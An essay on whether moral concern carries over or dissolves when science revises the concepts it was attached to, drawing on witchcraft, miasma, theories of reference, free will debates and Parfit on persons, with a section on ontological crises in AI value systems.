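# What happens to moral concern when science changes the concept it was attached to

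## The question and how to recognise an answer

English law stopped punishing witches in 1736 and did not start punishing another group in their place. But people who have stopped believing in the soul still treat killing as one of the worst things a person can do. Both concerns rested on beliefs that many people later abandoned, but only the concern about killing survived.

The contrast needs qualifying for witches, because the Act that ended the prosecutions (reprinted under a mistaken date in Mysterious Britain's *Witchcraft Act 1763*) also set a year in prison and four sessions in the pillory for anyone who should "pretend to exercise" witchcraft or tell fortunes. But the stated reason was that such people defraud the ignorant, which is a different wrong from killing a neighbour's child with the devil's help.

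The question is what happens to moral concern when people revise or drop the concept it was attached to, and what predicts whether the concern moves or disappears. It arises for souls, witches, the bad air (miasma) once thought to cause disease, the vital force once thought to explain life, and the old doctrine that animals are machines. More recently, it has come up for artificial agents.

### The terms

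A *moral category* is a concept that, when people apply it to something, changes how they think that thing ought to be treated or judged. "Witch" and "person" are examples. "Left-handed" is not a moral category today, though it may have been in the past.

Many moral categories depend on a *posit*, something people believe exists because a theory requires it to explain what they observe. The soul was a posit, and so was caloric, the fluid that chemists once believed made things warm. People can't observe a posit directly, so they also need a *marker*, an observable sign they use to decide that the category applies. Speech, for example, served as a marker of having a soul.

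The markers people use to apply a category can fail even when the category itself has not changed. Doctors used to tell the dead from the living by heartbeat and breathing. Then mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had irreversibly stopped working. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) traces how a 1968 report by a Harvard Medical School committee helped a new concept, brain death, gain acceptance, along with new norms about when doctors may disconnect a patient or remove organs. One can ask whether the heartbeat had only been a sign of life or was part of what people meant by life. Older concepts often leave such questions unsettled until a new situation requires an answer.

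The *ground of concern* is the feature that people think makes a being owed concern, such as the capacity to suffer. It is easy to confuse with a marker. On the old view, speech was evidence of a soul, and the soul was the reason the speaker mattered. Someone who mistakes the evidence for the reason will conclude that a creature without speech is owed nothing, even if it has whatever made speakers matter.

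A *successor concept* serves the same function as an older concept after the theory behind the older one changes, but it need not resemble the concept it replaces. For example, the disordered motion of particles succeeded caloric because it also explains why water is warm. Similarly, Hopster and Löhr (2023) find that when people deliberately redesign concepts under pressure from new technology, they usually aim first to preserve a concept's function and second to improve it.

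In *carry-over*, the moral concern attached to the old concept passes to its successor. For example, a person may once have thought murder wrong because it violates an immortal soul, and now think it wrong because it ends a conscious life. In *dissolution*, the concern lapses without passing to a successor, as happened with witchcraft. A new concept can still take over the old one's explanatory role without taking over its moral role. Disease came to explain many of the deaths of cattle and children once attributed to witchcraft, but the blame directed at witches did not pass to disease.

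### Changes of fact, principle and practice

When a society stops doing something, the cause may be a new belief about the facts, a new moral principle, or just new circumstances. These causes look alike from a distance. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay on how moral concern has shrunk over the centuries, quotes C. S. Lewis on the example of witches. Lewis argued that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, much as a man might stop setting mousetraps because he thinks the house has no mice, without becoming kinder to mice. In his view, if people still thought that some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers they got in return to kill people or drive them mad, they would want the death penalty back.

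This is plausible, but it is a claim about what people would do if they believed again, and Lewis offered little support for it beyond expecting the reader to agree. Evidence would have to come from the people who kept the belief. If they still wanted witches hanged while the sceptics did not, the difference in belief explains the change. If the believers also stopped wanting witches hanged, some moral principle had changed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) sets a similar condition for the general argument. An apparent moral disagreement between two societies may really be a disagreement about facts, for instance about the soul, but someone has to show that this is the best explanation of the case.

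People can change their moral principles without learning new facts. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, gives the example of workplace sexism, which people used to regard as a morally neutral part of life and now regard as wrong. Those who changed their minds did not have to learn that it was happening.

Practice can also change while beliefs about right and wrong stay the same. Violence and murder in Europe have fallen steeply since about 1450, and Sauer and colleagues report the suggestion that this happened largely because early modern states got better at keeping the peace. *The Narrowing Circle* makes a similar but more speculative argument about treason. The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades. The essay attributes this to the country's safety from invasion and predicts that the restraint would disappear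 under a real threat.

The three are rarely separate in actual history. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann takes the abolition of slavery as the test case and argues that changes in belief and institutions were deeply intertwined. We also can't assume that the change in belief came first. The philosopher Michelle Moody-Adams describes moral progress in practices as putting into effect insights already gained, but Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes that order. So a historical case bears on carry-over only to the extent that we can identify a change in what people believed to exist and then trace what happened to their principles. That may be impossible where a new law, a new economy and a new science all arrived within a generation.

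### What can happen to the concern

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on how values should respond to scientific discovery, describes an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is only particles in motion. The example is artificial, which makes the four possible outcomes easy to see.

1. **The concern moves whole.** The species goes on valuing warm water, now under a different description. In a real case the law would keep its penalties and conduct would hardly change, while the arguments people gave would swap the old reason for a new one. The old word might survive or not.

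2. **It divides among several successors.** Suppose the species had always lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper. Physics would then leave it with two things where it had valued one, and it would have to decide whether it still cared about both. The sign of this in the record is a new distinction: two legal rules where one had been enough, a compound word such as "brain-dead", and arguments over which half inherits the old duties.

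3. **It changes its target.** A believer who holds that goodness is whatever God commands, and who then loses the belief in God, might look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that. Here the vocabulary and the forms of conduct persist, and the thing on the receiving end is one that the old concept did not cover.

4. **It lapses.** Legislators repeal the law and put nothing equivalent in its place, people stop acting on the concern, and after a while they stop arguing about it. The word lives on in stories and figures of speech.

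No single kind of record settles which outcome occurred. Law tends to change after conduct does. UK Parliament's *Witchcraft* dates the last English trials to 1717, nineteen years before the repeal. Conduct is not conclusive either, because people can treat something well for reasons other than concern for it. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* classes that as treating a being as if it had moral status, since the reason is not for the animal's own sake. A statute against cruelty written on Kant's grounds would protect horses, but it would be weak evidence that anyone cared about horses for their own sake.

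Written arguments are the best guide to what a concern is attached to, but they come mostly from educated people, and people can invent reasons for what they were going to do anyway. Vocabulary is the weakest of the four kinds of record, because people can easily keep using a word after they give up the belief behind it. Where the records conflict, it seems reasonable to judge from conduct whether the concern still exists and from argument what it is now about.

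### Protecting, blaming and defending

The cases include different kinds of moral category. "Person" marks someone to protect, "witch" marks someone to blame, and honour is a standing that its holder must defend, at one time by duelling if necessary. Philosophers call the strongest form of protected status full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status describes it as a very stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly causing it to suffer. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly.

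The harm done by dropping a concept depends on whether the concept assigned blame or gave protection. An accused witch was also a neighbour and a person, so when people dropped the concept of a witch, she still had the ordinary protections attached to those other categories. A being that loses a protective category may have no other protection. The dissolution of "witch" is therefore poor evidence that the dissolution of "person" would be harmless, even if people dropped both concepts by the same mechanism.

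Sharing the successor theory also affects which cases people remember. Research on moral progress has concentrated on the widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count, and Sauer and colleagues complain that other kinds of change get much less attention. *The Narrowing Circle* goes further, charging that historians of the widening circle count the beings that came in and define away the ones that went out. Gods, spirits and sacred places once made up a large part of what people felt they had to respect, and almost all of them have dropped out of moral concern in the modern West. Someone who is sure that they never existed does not count this as a loss. The essay does not show that anyone was wronged by this, but it does show that people who share the successor theory will list too few cases in which a protective category dissolved, which are the cases one would most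 want to study.

### Why the question comes up for AI

An AI system whose goals concern persons depends on some concept of a person, and a system that learns will revise its concepts. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) argues that an agent stuck with one ontology is not very powerful, so its builders will want it to be able to adopt a better one. A goal written in the old terms may then have no definite meaning in the new ones, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what it should try to do. The goal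 "keep these people from harm" could become unclear in the same way if the agent revised its concept of a person.

Pressure can also come from outside the system. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training fixes an AI's values in the vocabulary of one moment, and that the spread of AI then changes what that vocabulary means. "Transparency" meant giving a clear explanation of one's reasoning. Once a system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, the word could mean either explaining clearly or revealing the actual reasoning, and the original training does not settle which. The concept of a person could come under similar pressure. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in *Introduction*, ask whether a robot that looks and acts like a human being is a person or an inert machine, and existing usage does not obviously settle the question.

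Both arguments are about what could happen. De Blanc's agent has a *utility function*, an explicit rule that gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Language models acquire whatever values they have from training on text and feedback, and it is unclear how far the analysis applies to them. The history is relevant because De Blanc closes by asking researchers to find out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and people have done this many times. The plainest example, according to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, is a believer's loss of faith.

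### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can show which responses to a changed concept are consistent and what each one commits a person to, but not which response people will choose. Arbital recommends carry-over as the default, but acknowledges that an agent that erased the old value entirely would be just as consistent as one that kept it.

Historical cases show what people did over generations when the stakes were real. They are few, nobody can rerun them, and the selection problem above applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism adds two worries about anthropological evidence that also apply to history: observers bring their own preconceptions, and they describe cultures full of dissenters as uniform. Counts of moral words in large collections of old text can date a shift more precisely than a historian's reading, but counts alone can't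 distinguish a sincere use of "soul" from a figure of speech.

Experiments can isolate a cause by telling one group of people that science has explained a concept away and telling another group nothing. Results in experimental philosophy replicate comparatively well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, though psychology has relied heavily on American undergraduates as subjects. These experiments also usually last minutes, whereas belief in witches took generations to die out.

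Formal theory makes every step of translating a value explicit, but only for very small worlds. De Blanc describes the paper's method as ad hoc and as computationally out of reach for large ontologies. Tests of AI models work with real systems and can vary the concept directly. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five accounts of what the word "I" refers to, among them the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the goal it pursues, to see whether behaviour changed with the account. Such a test can show that a change of concept alters conduct, but not whether any concern lies behind the conduct, because the experimenters deliberately left open whether the models have any capacities beyond generating text.

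## Philosophical arguments: whether a concept, and the reason to care, outlive a false theory

When a theory turns out to be false, we can ask whether the words people learned with it still *refer*, meaning that they pick something out, and whether the reasons people had for caring are still reasons. Either can survive without the other. "Witch" might go on naming certain people in a village after everyone there has lost any reason to fear them, and someone who thinks that "soul" names nothing may still have a good reason not to kill.

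### Two theories of reference

*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) sets out the two leading theories of how a word refers. On the *descriptivist* theory, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits that description uniquely or best. If nothing comes close, the word refers to nothing. On the *causal-historical* theory, someone introduces the word for a particular thing, and others learn it from that person and pass it on, in a chain that reaches the present. Speakers may attach descriptions to the word, but these do not determine what it refers to and may all be false.

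Nearly all philosophers were descriptivists until the 1970s, when Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam changed many of their minds. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, review the standard examples. Kripke imagined discovering that tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion had fooled everyone who ever looked at one. He thought "tiger" would still refer to those animals, so we would have been wrong about tigers. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that seems exactly like water but is not H2O. Most philosophers of language judge that this liquid is not water, although it fits the description ordinary speakers associate with the word.

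The choice of theory can lead people to draw opposite conclusions from the same discovery. *Eliminativists* about a concept hold that if the theory behind it is badly wrong, the thing does not exist and the concept should be dropped. *Preservationists*, whom some writers call revisionists, hold that the thing exists but people had false beliefs about it, and that they should keep the concept and correct it.

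McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, uses "witch" as an example. If the word refers by description, and the description is "someone who has a pact with Satan", then there are no witches and never were, because nobody has such a pact. If it refers by causal history, and people first used it for real neighbours who knew how to heal with herbs and old pagan lore, then witches exist, and the villagers were wrong about what witches were.

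The word "water" shows the same split, though here nobody is drawn to the eliminativist conclusion. Educated Europeans long took water to be an element. If being an element is part of the description that fixes what the word refers to, the chemists who broke water down into hydrogen and oxygen discovered that water doesn't exist. If the word refers by causal history, they discovered what the stuff in rivers is made of. A descriptivist can avoid the first conclusion by saying that being an element was never an essential part of the description, and that H2O fits the rest well enough. But as Caruso (2015) notes in *Free will eliminativism*, descriptivists differ over how much of a theory has to be true for its terms to refer, so this reply is open only to the less strict ones.

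Martí argues in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that the causal-historical theory can apply to words for things with no hidden structure. She says Putnam's example is commonly misread as limiting the theory to things that have one, which would make it useless for most moral categories. The people who introduce a word pick out some examples, and the word then covers whatever is relevantly similar to them, which may mean similar in looks or function. "Person" could therefore refer in this way even if persons share no hidden structure.

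### Arguments from reference

In the early 1980s Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich argued that beliefs and desires do not exist. They saw these as posits of a folk theory of the mind, which the sciences of mind and brain were showing to be spectacularly false. William Lycan objected in 1988 that even if the theory is false, their conclusion follows only if the word "belief" refers to whatever fits the theory's description of belief. Lycan leaned towards Putnam's theory of reference instead, and was willing to give up much of common sense about belief without concluding that we had stopped talking about belief.

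The objection applies equally to moral categories. Someone who argues that there are no persons because there are no souls assumes that "person" refers to whatever fits a description that includes having a soul. Without that premise, the discovery that there are no souls shows only that we were wrong about what persons are.

Mallon and colleagues, now including Stich, call inferences of this kind *arguments from reference*. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that a term does or does not refer, and draws a conclusion about what exists or what we can know. They find this pattern throughout philosophy. For instance, some philosophers deny that races exist because nothing fits what ordinary people believe about race, and their opponents reply with a causal-historical account of how the word refers. Mallon and colleagues think both sides should stop arguing this way.

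Their reason is that philosophers choose between theories of reference by consulting intuitions about cases, and the intuitions vary. One of Kripke's cases concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose all that most people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and suppose that he in fact stole the proof from a man named Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that when such people say "Gödel", they mean Gödel, the thief. In 2004 the same four authors reported giving versions of this story to Americans and to students in Hong Kong. Most of the Americans agreed with Kripke, while most of the Hong Kong students gave the descriptivist answer, that the name refers to the man who really found the proof. Both minorities were large, and on one version 45 percent of the Americans gave the descriptivist answer.

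One could respond that words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Then one person could truly say "Beliefs do not exist" while a colleague truly says that they do, and they wouldn't contradict each other because "beliefs" would refer differently for each of them. But there are so many cases to have intuitions about that hardly anyone knows which group they belong to, so nobody could tell whether two people who seem to disagree really do. Mallon and colleagues find this absurd and conclude that philosophers must give up arguments from reference.

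Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the experiment's question leaves open whose point of view to take. The share of answers on Kripke's side fell to 22 percent when they stressed what the speaker in the story knows, and rose to 57 percent when they stressed what the narrator knows. Later experimenters who removed the ambiguity still found differences between cultures, so the variation is probably real, though its size depends heavily on the wording. Devitt and Porter have a more basic objection. They think people's opinions about reference are poor evidence, and that the way people use words is better evidence. Studying usage would give philosophers another way to choose a theory, and might rescue some arguments from reference. It does not rescue the arguments about souls or witches as they stand, because the people who make them rarely offer evidence about either opinions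 or usage.

### Discretionism

Shaun Nichols, another of the four, accommodates the variation with *discretionism*, the view that some terms have more than one convention of reference, so a sentence such as "Free will exists" can be true in one context and false in another. The same speaker can use both conventions. Two things help decide which one applies, and the first is charity. When the philosopher Galen Strawson says that free will does not exist, he means that nothing fits the usual description, and it would be perverse to interpret him as talking about whatever people have been referring to all along. When Manuel Vargas says that free will is not what we thought, a strict descriptive reading would make his sentence contradict itself. Nichols concludes that both are right.

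The second is practical interest. Nichols holds that neither convention is a mistake, so people may consult their interests in deciding which to adopt. With moral categories, this discretion means that people can ask what they want from a concept before they decide whether the thing exists.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, provide the evidence that ordinary speakers have both conventions. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a beast that old writers described as having a head like a bull's, scales on its back and a gaze that killed anyone who met it. Participants were also told that the descriptions probably came from encounters with wildebeest. So nothing fits the description, but the causal chain begins with a real animal.

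In the first experiment, participants said whether catoblepas are more like rabbits, which exist, or goblins, which do not. Those who had just read a neutral passage about the dinosaur triceratops tended to give the descriptivist answer, that catoblepas do not exist. Others had read that early scientists held many false beliefs about triceratops, for instance that it was a bison, in a passage which implied that those scientists were talking about the same animal all along. This second group gave the descriptivist answer significantly less often.

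In the second experiment, which left out the deadly gaze, people agreed more that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest than that catoblepas exist, even though wildebeest exist. In the third, people leaned towards accepting "Catoblepas are wildebeests" and rejecting "Wildebeests are catoblepas". They also accepted the first sentence more readily than "Catoblepas exist", and that gap remained when the same people saw both sentences side by side. The fourth experiment made the causal history more prominent. Participants now clearly agreed that catoblepas are wildebeest but still denied that catoblepas exist.

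Nichols and colleagues explain these near-contradictions by a switch between conventions. A sentence with "catoblepas" as its subject presupposes that catoblepas exist, so a cooperative reader looks for a reading on which they do, and the causal-historical reading is one. But "Catoblepas exist" does not presuppose this, so the reader can use the description, which nothing fits.

Other experimenters have found similar behaviour with familiar words. Devitt and Porter describe an older study by Braisby, Franks and Hampton about a cat, Tibby, who turns out to be a robot under Martian control. A significant number of participants gave the same verdict on "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and on a sentence saying that Tibby is not a cat. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two opposed criteria for what counts as water, relying more on superficial properties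 in a legal setting and more on deep structure in a scientific one.

There is also evidence against the view that words like "water" have two meanings. Devitt and Porter argue that a word with two meanings ought to have two regular uses, as "bank" does, and that it seems never to have occurred to most people that "water" has two meanings. When another team let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17 percent chose that answer. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), 600 people answered questions about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar substance but differed in deep structure. Their answers did not confirm that such terms are ambiguous, and fitted the view that deep structure alone determines whether a sample counts as the substance.

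Devitt and Porter ran their own catoblepas experiments, hoping to vindicate Kripke and Putnam. They rewrote the story so that the medieval writers were early biologists who had watched real wildebeest. Participants split almost evenly when they saw a descriptivist and a causal-historical statement together. Those who saw only one mostly accepted it, whichever it was. Martí doubts that such first reactions show what people think. About 80 percent of Martí's students say that pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", but they take it back after a short discussion. Devitt and Porter came to suspect that people contradict themselves in these experiments because the words are new to them or the stories are too fantastic.

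So discretionism has some support as an account of how people handle strange animals and Martian cats. It is less certain to hold for "soul" or "person", which people have used in earnest all their lives. Those words may also change their reference without anyone exercising discretion. In experiments by Koch and Wiegmann, people judged that words such as "water" and "salt" switch reference after speakers have constantly applied them to a different kind of thing. A moral word could come to express a successor concept in the same way.

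### Free will: whether to drop the concept or keep it

The dispute over free will is the best-developed one of this kind in which a moral practice is at stake, since many people think that blame and punishment are deserved only if the wrongdoer acted freely. Both sides start from Nichols's claim that the ordinary notion of free will contains an error. When experimenters describe a universe in which earlier causes determine everything, most participants say that nobody in it has free will, so people seem to think of free choices as undetermined. The two sides disagree about whether the discovery that our choices are determined would show that there is no free will, or only that free will is not what we thought.

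*(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will* (Turner, 2013) traces the appeal to reference through Antony Flew in 1955 and Mark Heller in 1996. In a thought experiment Heller borrowed from Putnam, all cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. We should then say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. In the same way, "free" might name whatever our standard examples of free action have in common, even if that turns out to be compatible with determinism.

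Caruso thinks that free will disappears on either theory of reference. On the descriptivist theory, it disappears because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical theory, the answer depends on what people were naming when they introduced the term. They couldn't point at free will as they could at a whale, so Caruso proposes that they were naming an experience, the feeling of acting freely. People would probably never have come up with the idea if all action felt like automatic writing or spelling out messages on a Ouija board, which people do voluntarily but with no sense of doing so. Defenders of free will have also long appealed to the feeling of acting freely as evidence. But according to Caruso, when we have that feeling, our choices feel undetermined to us. If they are determined, the feeling is an illusion and the term has never referred to anything.

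A preservationist might say instead that people were naming whatever ability makes praise and blame appropriate. Caruso replies that practices of blame differ too much for this to work, since some societies punish an offender's relatives, who had no control over the offence.

McCormick answers Caruso with a dilemma. If "free will" really refers by causal history, the original naming needed only a set of similar examples, without a theory about them. Our experiences of acting freely may have several things in common, including that we are responding to reasons, and that ability exists. Caruso gets the term to fail only by insisting that its target was *undetermined* choice, which makes its reference depend on a description after all. If the original naming did fail, people can still attach the old term to a real kind of agency close to the one they were aiming at, if there is one.

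The first half of this seems right as a point about the theory. The second half concedes a good deal, because McCormick accepts that a second naming changes the subject and defends it by saying that the people doing it would say so openly. In that case, the old name survives but refers to a successor concept, which needs its own argument for inheriting the old concept's moral role.

McCormick argues that the moral stakes should decide which convention we use. Imagine a healer, Anne, in a village that burns witches. By the causal-historical convention, a scholar who wants to learn about herbs may be able to say truly that witches exist and Anne is one of them. But saying so could get her killed, and the scholar can call her a healer instead without harming anyone. So everyone ought to use the strict description, on which there are no witches. With free will, McCormick argues, the stakes favor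 the causal-historical convention. Suppose a war criminal is on trial, and a woman whose child he killed asks the court to hold him responsible. If the court agrees with his lawyers that nobody is ever responsible, it adds to the insult of the crime. Eliminativists worry about harming people who do not deserve it, which is a serious concern, but McCormick thinks that protecting and defending victims matters more.

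The example makes the comparison look more lopsided than it is. As McCormick acknowledges, Caruso and another eliminativist, Derk Pereboom, would still detain dangerous people, much as a state may quarantine the carrier of a disease without blaming the carrier. The victim would lose the court's statement that the man deserves what he gets. That may be a grave loss, but it is a smaller one than seeing him walk free. McCormick's argument also runs in an unusual order. Lycan's opponents went from a claim about reference to a claim about what exists, whereas McCormick goes from what we ought to care about to how the word should refer. If that is legitimate, we cannot learn from reference whether to go on caring, because we have to know that already to choose the convention.

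Vargas tries to meet the problem by looking at what the concept does. As McCormick (2013) explains in *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, Vargas's method separates what we think about responsibility from what we ought to think about it. The concept's role is to organise and justify the different ways we treat one another, mainly through praise and blame. We may give up any implausible part of the concept as long as the rest can fill that role. The beliefs we give up sometimes played no part in fixing what "responsibility" refers to. If they did, the word will come to refer to a neighbouring property. Vargas regards that as harmless if the new property supports the same inferences and practices and carries the same weight when people deliberate.

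Critics have accused Vargas of changing the subject. Michael McKenna notes that chemists could discover what water is, but it is unclear whether responsibility is anything beyond our concept of it. McCormick thinks Vargas can answer this, because the method starts from the job that everyone in the debate wants the concept to do. Vargas's justification for praising and blaming is harder to defend. He argues that the practice makes people more sensitive to moral considerations, but the fact that people value this sensitivity does not prove that it is valuable. Even if it is, it does not follow that we should keep every practice that promotes it. Pereboom suggests that admonition and encouragement would do as well, without blame. So even if a concept keeps its name, reference and function, people may be wrong to go on using it as they do.

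### Whether the reason to care survives

The corresponding worry about persons is that we might be right that they exist but wrong that they matter. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, follows this problem through a long exchange between Derek Parfit and Mark Johnston.

Parfit defended *reductionism about persons*, the view that a person's existence consists in a brain and body and a series of physical and mental events, with no further fact such as a soul. On this view, the links between people and their own futures are mainly psychological. People keep memories, carry out earlier intentions, and are connected to more distant times by overlapping chains of such links. Parfit called this psychological relation "relation R".

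Parfit argued that relation R matters more than identity by imagining a surgeon who transplants each half of a man's brain into a separate body just like his own. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet what has happened to him seems about as good as ordinary survival, and is certainly not as bad as death. Parfit concluded that the man has as much reason to care about both patients' futures as he would about his own. Relation R normally links a person to only one future person, so nobody has to ask whether it or identity matters more.

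That example concerns the special interest people take in their own futures. Johnston attributes to Parfit a more general argument, which would cover moral concern as well, and calls it the *argument from below*:

1. Personal identity consists in certain other facts, such as facts about physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact consists in certain others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
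3. So personal identity cannot be important. Only the facts it consists in can be.

The first premise is reductionism, the view that a person consists in a brain, a body and a series of events. Parfit held this view partly on empirical grounds. Strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in a soul, but we have none. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because someone could accept reductionism and still hold that persons matter in their own right.

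Johnston tried to show that the second premise leads to absurdity. Suppose that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles and their paths through space and time. Particles do not matter in themselves. By the second premise, then, nothing matters, including persons and the psychological connections that Parfit wanted to put in their place. Since that is absurd, Johnston rejected the premise. A thing can have a value that is not simply the sum or upshot of the value of what it consists in. A painting can matter for its own sake, although the canvas and paint matter only because they make up the painting.

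If Johnston is right, learning what persons consist in gives nobody a reason to care about them less, and the old concern can carry over unchanged to the new account. The rule of "rescuing" values in the Arbital essay leads to a similar conclusion. But Johnston's principle is very permissive, because it allows persons to matter apart from their parts and would allow the same for noble blood or the honour of a regiment. It defeats one argument for dropping a concern, but anyone who wants to keep the concern still has to say why it was a good one.

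In reply, Parfit agreed that the second premise is false as a general rule, and restricted it to cases where the relation between the two sets of facts is purely conceptual. For example, if you know that a small group of trees is growing on a hill and someone tells you that there is a copse there, you learn only another way to describe the trees. Parfit thought that personal identity is like this. If you knew everything about your physical and psychological continuity over the next ten years, being told whether you will survive would give you no further facts. But someone could know everything about the particles that make up a man named Sam and still have a great deal to learn about Sam. The restricted premise therefore applies to personal identity but not to particles, so the argument no longer leads to nihilism.

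Johnston replied that reductionism about persons is not a conceptual truth, because nobody can find out that there are no souls by reflecting on the word "person". Parfit himself concedes this in his remark about reincarnation. If the relation between persons and continuity is not purely conceptual, the restricted premise does not apply to it, and personal identity may matter after all. Hidalgo thinks Parfit has no adequate answer.

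We need observation to find out that the hill has only trees on it, but once we know that, calling them a copse adds nothing. A defender of Parfit could say that, similarly, evidence tells us whether there are souls, and if there are none, the rest is a matter of how we use the word "person". Whether this works depends on whether the oracle's listener really has nothing left to learn, and intuitions differ on that.

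Hidalgo prefers to rebuild the position on Buddhist lines, following Mark Siderits's reading of the doctrine that there is no self. On this reading, an *ultimate* truth describes reality apart from our concepts and interests, while a *conventional* truth uses convenient fictions and reliably leads to successful practice. Ultimately, nothing with parts exists. A whole cannot be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. It cannot be distinct from them either, because it seems to get all its properties from them, so there is no reason to believe in it as an extra thing. Persons have parts, so ultimately there are no persons. Only simple elements ultimately exist, including particular instances of heat or wetness and the painfulness of painful feelings.

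It is still conventionally true that persons exist, because the fiction is useful. People who identify with their future selves look after their health and save for retirement, and people who expect others to hold them responsible behave better. Hidalgo compares choosing a convention about persons to choosing one about disease. We now talk of germs instead of an imbalance of humours because it helps us treat the sick, and we should likewise choose our convention about persons by its results.

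This changes the outcome of Johnston's argument. If painfulness is one of the elements that everything else consists in, and pain is bad, then something at the bottom level matters. One can then accept that only the constituents of things matter in their own right without concluding that nothing does.

The reply, however, works only for someone who counts feelings among the basic elements of the world. Johnston's argument assumed that all facts consist in facts about particles. A materialist will say that this includes the facts about pain, but the Buddhist reductionist has to deny that it does. The reply also depends on the claim that nothing with parts ultimately exists, which Hidalgo admits is revisionary, and on a reading of Buddhist doctrine that other scholars dispute.

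We usually think we have duties to particular people, such as respecting their rights, keeping our promises to them, and giving special weight to our friends and families. Hidalgo also argues that if persons are ultimately unreal, none of these duties can be basic. We would have only impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and, Hidalgo adds, to promote welfare. Murder would be wrong because it causes suffering and prevents welfare, but it would not also wrong the victim. On this view, moral concern survives but is directed at suffering and welfare rather than at persons. People are protected as persons only as long as the convention of treating them that way remains useful.

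Someone who stops believing in souls could therefore follow Johnston and go on caring about persons as before, follow Parfit and care about psychological connections, or follow Hidalgo and care about suffering wherever it occurs. Discovering that there are no souls would not show which of these to choose. Each argument is about what would justify carrying concern over, but we need experiments to find out whether people's conduct changes when they come to doubt free will or the self.

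The theories of reference do not help with prediction either. Caruso says that a liberal view of reference led people to keep "whale" after they learned that whales are not fish, and that a strict view led them to drop "witch" and "phlogiston". But the only evidence of which view people took is whether they kept using the word as the name of something real. McCormick runs into the same difficulty with Anne. The villagers could in principle have gone on believing in witches but stopped believing that witches made a pact with the devil, or decided that the pact was not so wicked. McCormick thinks this very unlikely, and remarks that some villagers must have tried to persuade their neighbours of something like it, without success. That is a guess about what frightened villagers would accept, and checking it requires historical evidence.

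## Witchcraft and miasma: two explanations of harm

People once blamed illness on witches, who were thought to do harm on purpose by magic, and on miasmas, which were thought to be poisons in the air that came off rotting matter and sickened whoever breathed them. Most educated Europeans had stopped believing in witches by the middle of the eighteenth century, and in miasmas by about the end of the nineteenth. Hardly anyone in Europe still feels a duty to root out witches, but people continued to feel a duty to keep houses, streets and water clean after they stopped believing in miasmas, and in some ways that duty became stricter.

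### Lewis's argument and the order of events

C. S. Lewis made his remark about witches and mousetraps in reply to someone who had cited the witch trials as proof that moral standards change. Lewis answered that only beliefs about the facts had changed, so ending the executions was an advance in knowledge but not in morality.

If so, the executions should have stopped because belief had already gone, but in the courts the executions mostly stopped first. In *The Decline of Witch Trials in Europe*, Hannam draws on Brian Levack and other historians to separate two stages. Trials and death sentences fell steeply in many places during the seventeenth century, and prosecutions mostly ended altogether in the eighteenth.

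Hannam attributes the fall to stricter standards of proof. Continental courts needed material evidence, good witnesses or a free confession to impose a death sentence, and the rules limited torture. Local magistrates ignored those limits during panics, but higher courts, at a distance from the panic, enforced them. The Parlement of Paris heard witchcraft cases on automatic appeal, and after about 1610 it confirmed far fewer death sentences. In Geneva, the authorities asked surgeons to look for the devil's mark on suspects. The surgeons, who had presumably seen many moles and boils on other patients, refused to say which marks were diabolical. Geneva executed only one person for witchcraft after 1625.

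Hannam argues that most senior judges can't have denied that witches existed, because they confirmed some executions. They doubted that anyone had proved the charge against the particular defendant. Levack also seems to give this caution the most weight. In his study of the decline of witch-hunting, in a volume by Ankarloo, Clark and colleagues, he spends more pages on it than on changes in belief, religion and society combined. Lemieux, in *Witch-Hunting in Early Modern Europe*, puts the death toll at around 50,000 and likewise traces the end of the hunts to the attitudes of the authorities, while popular belief endured.

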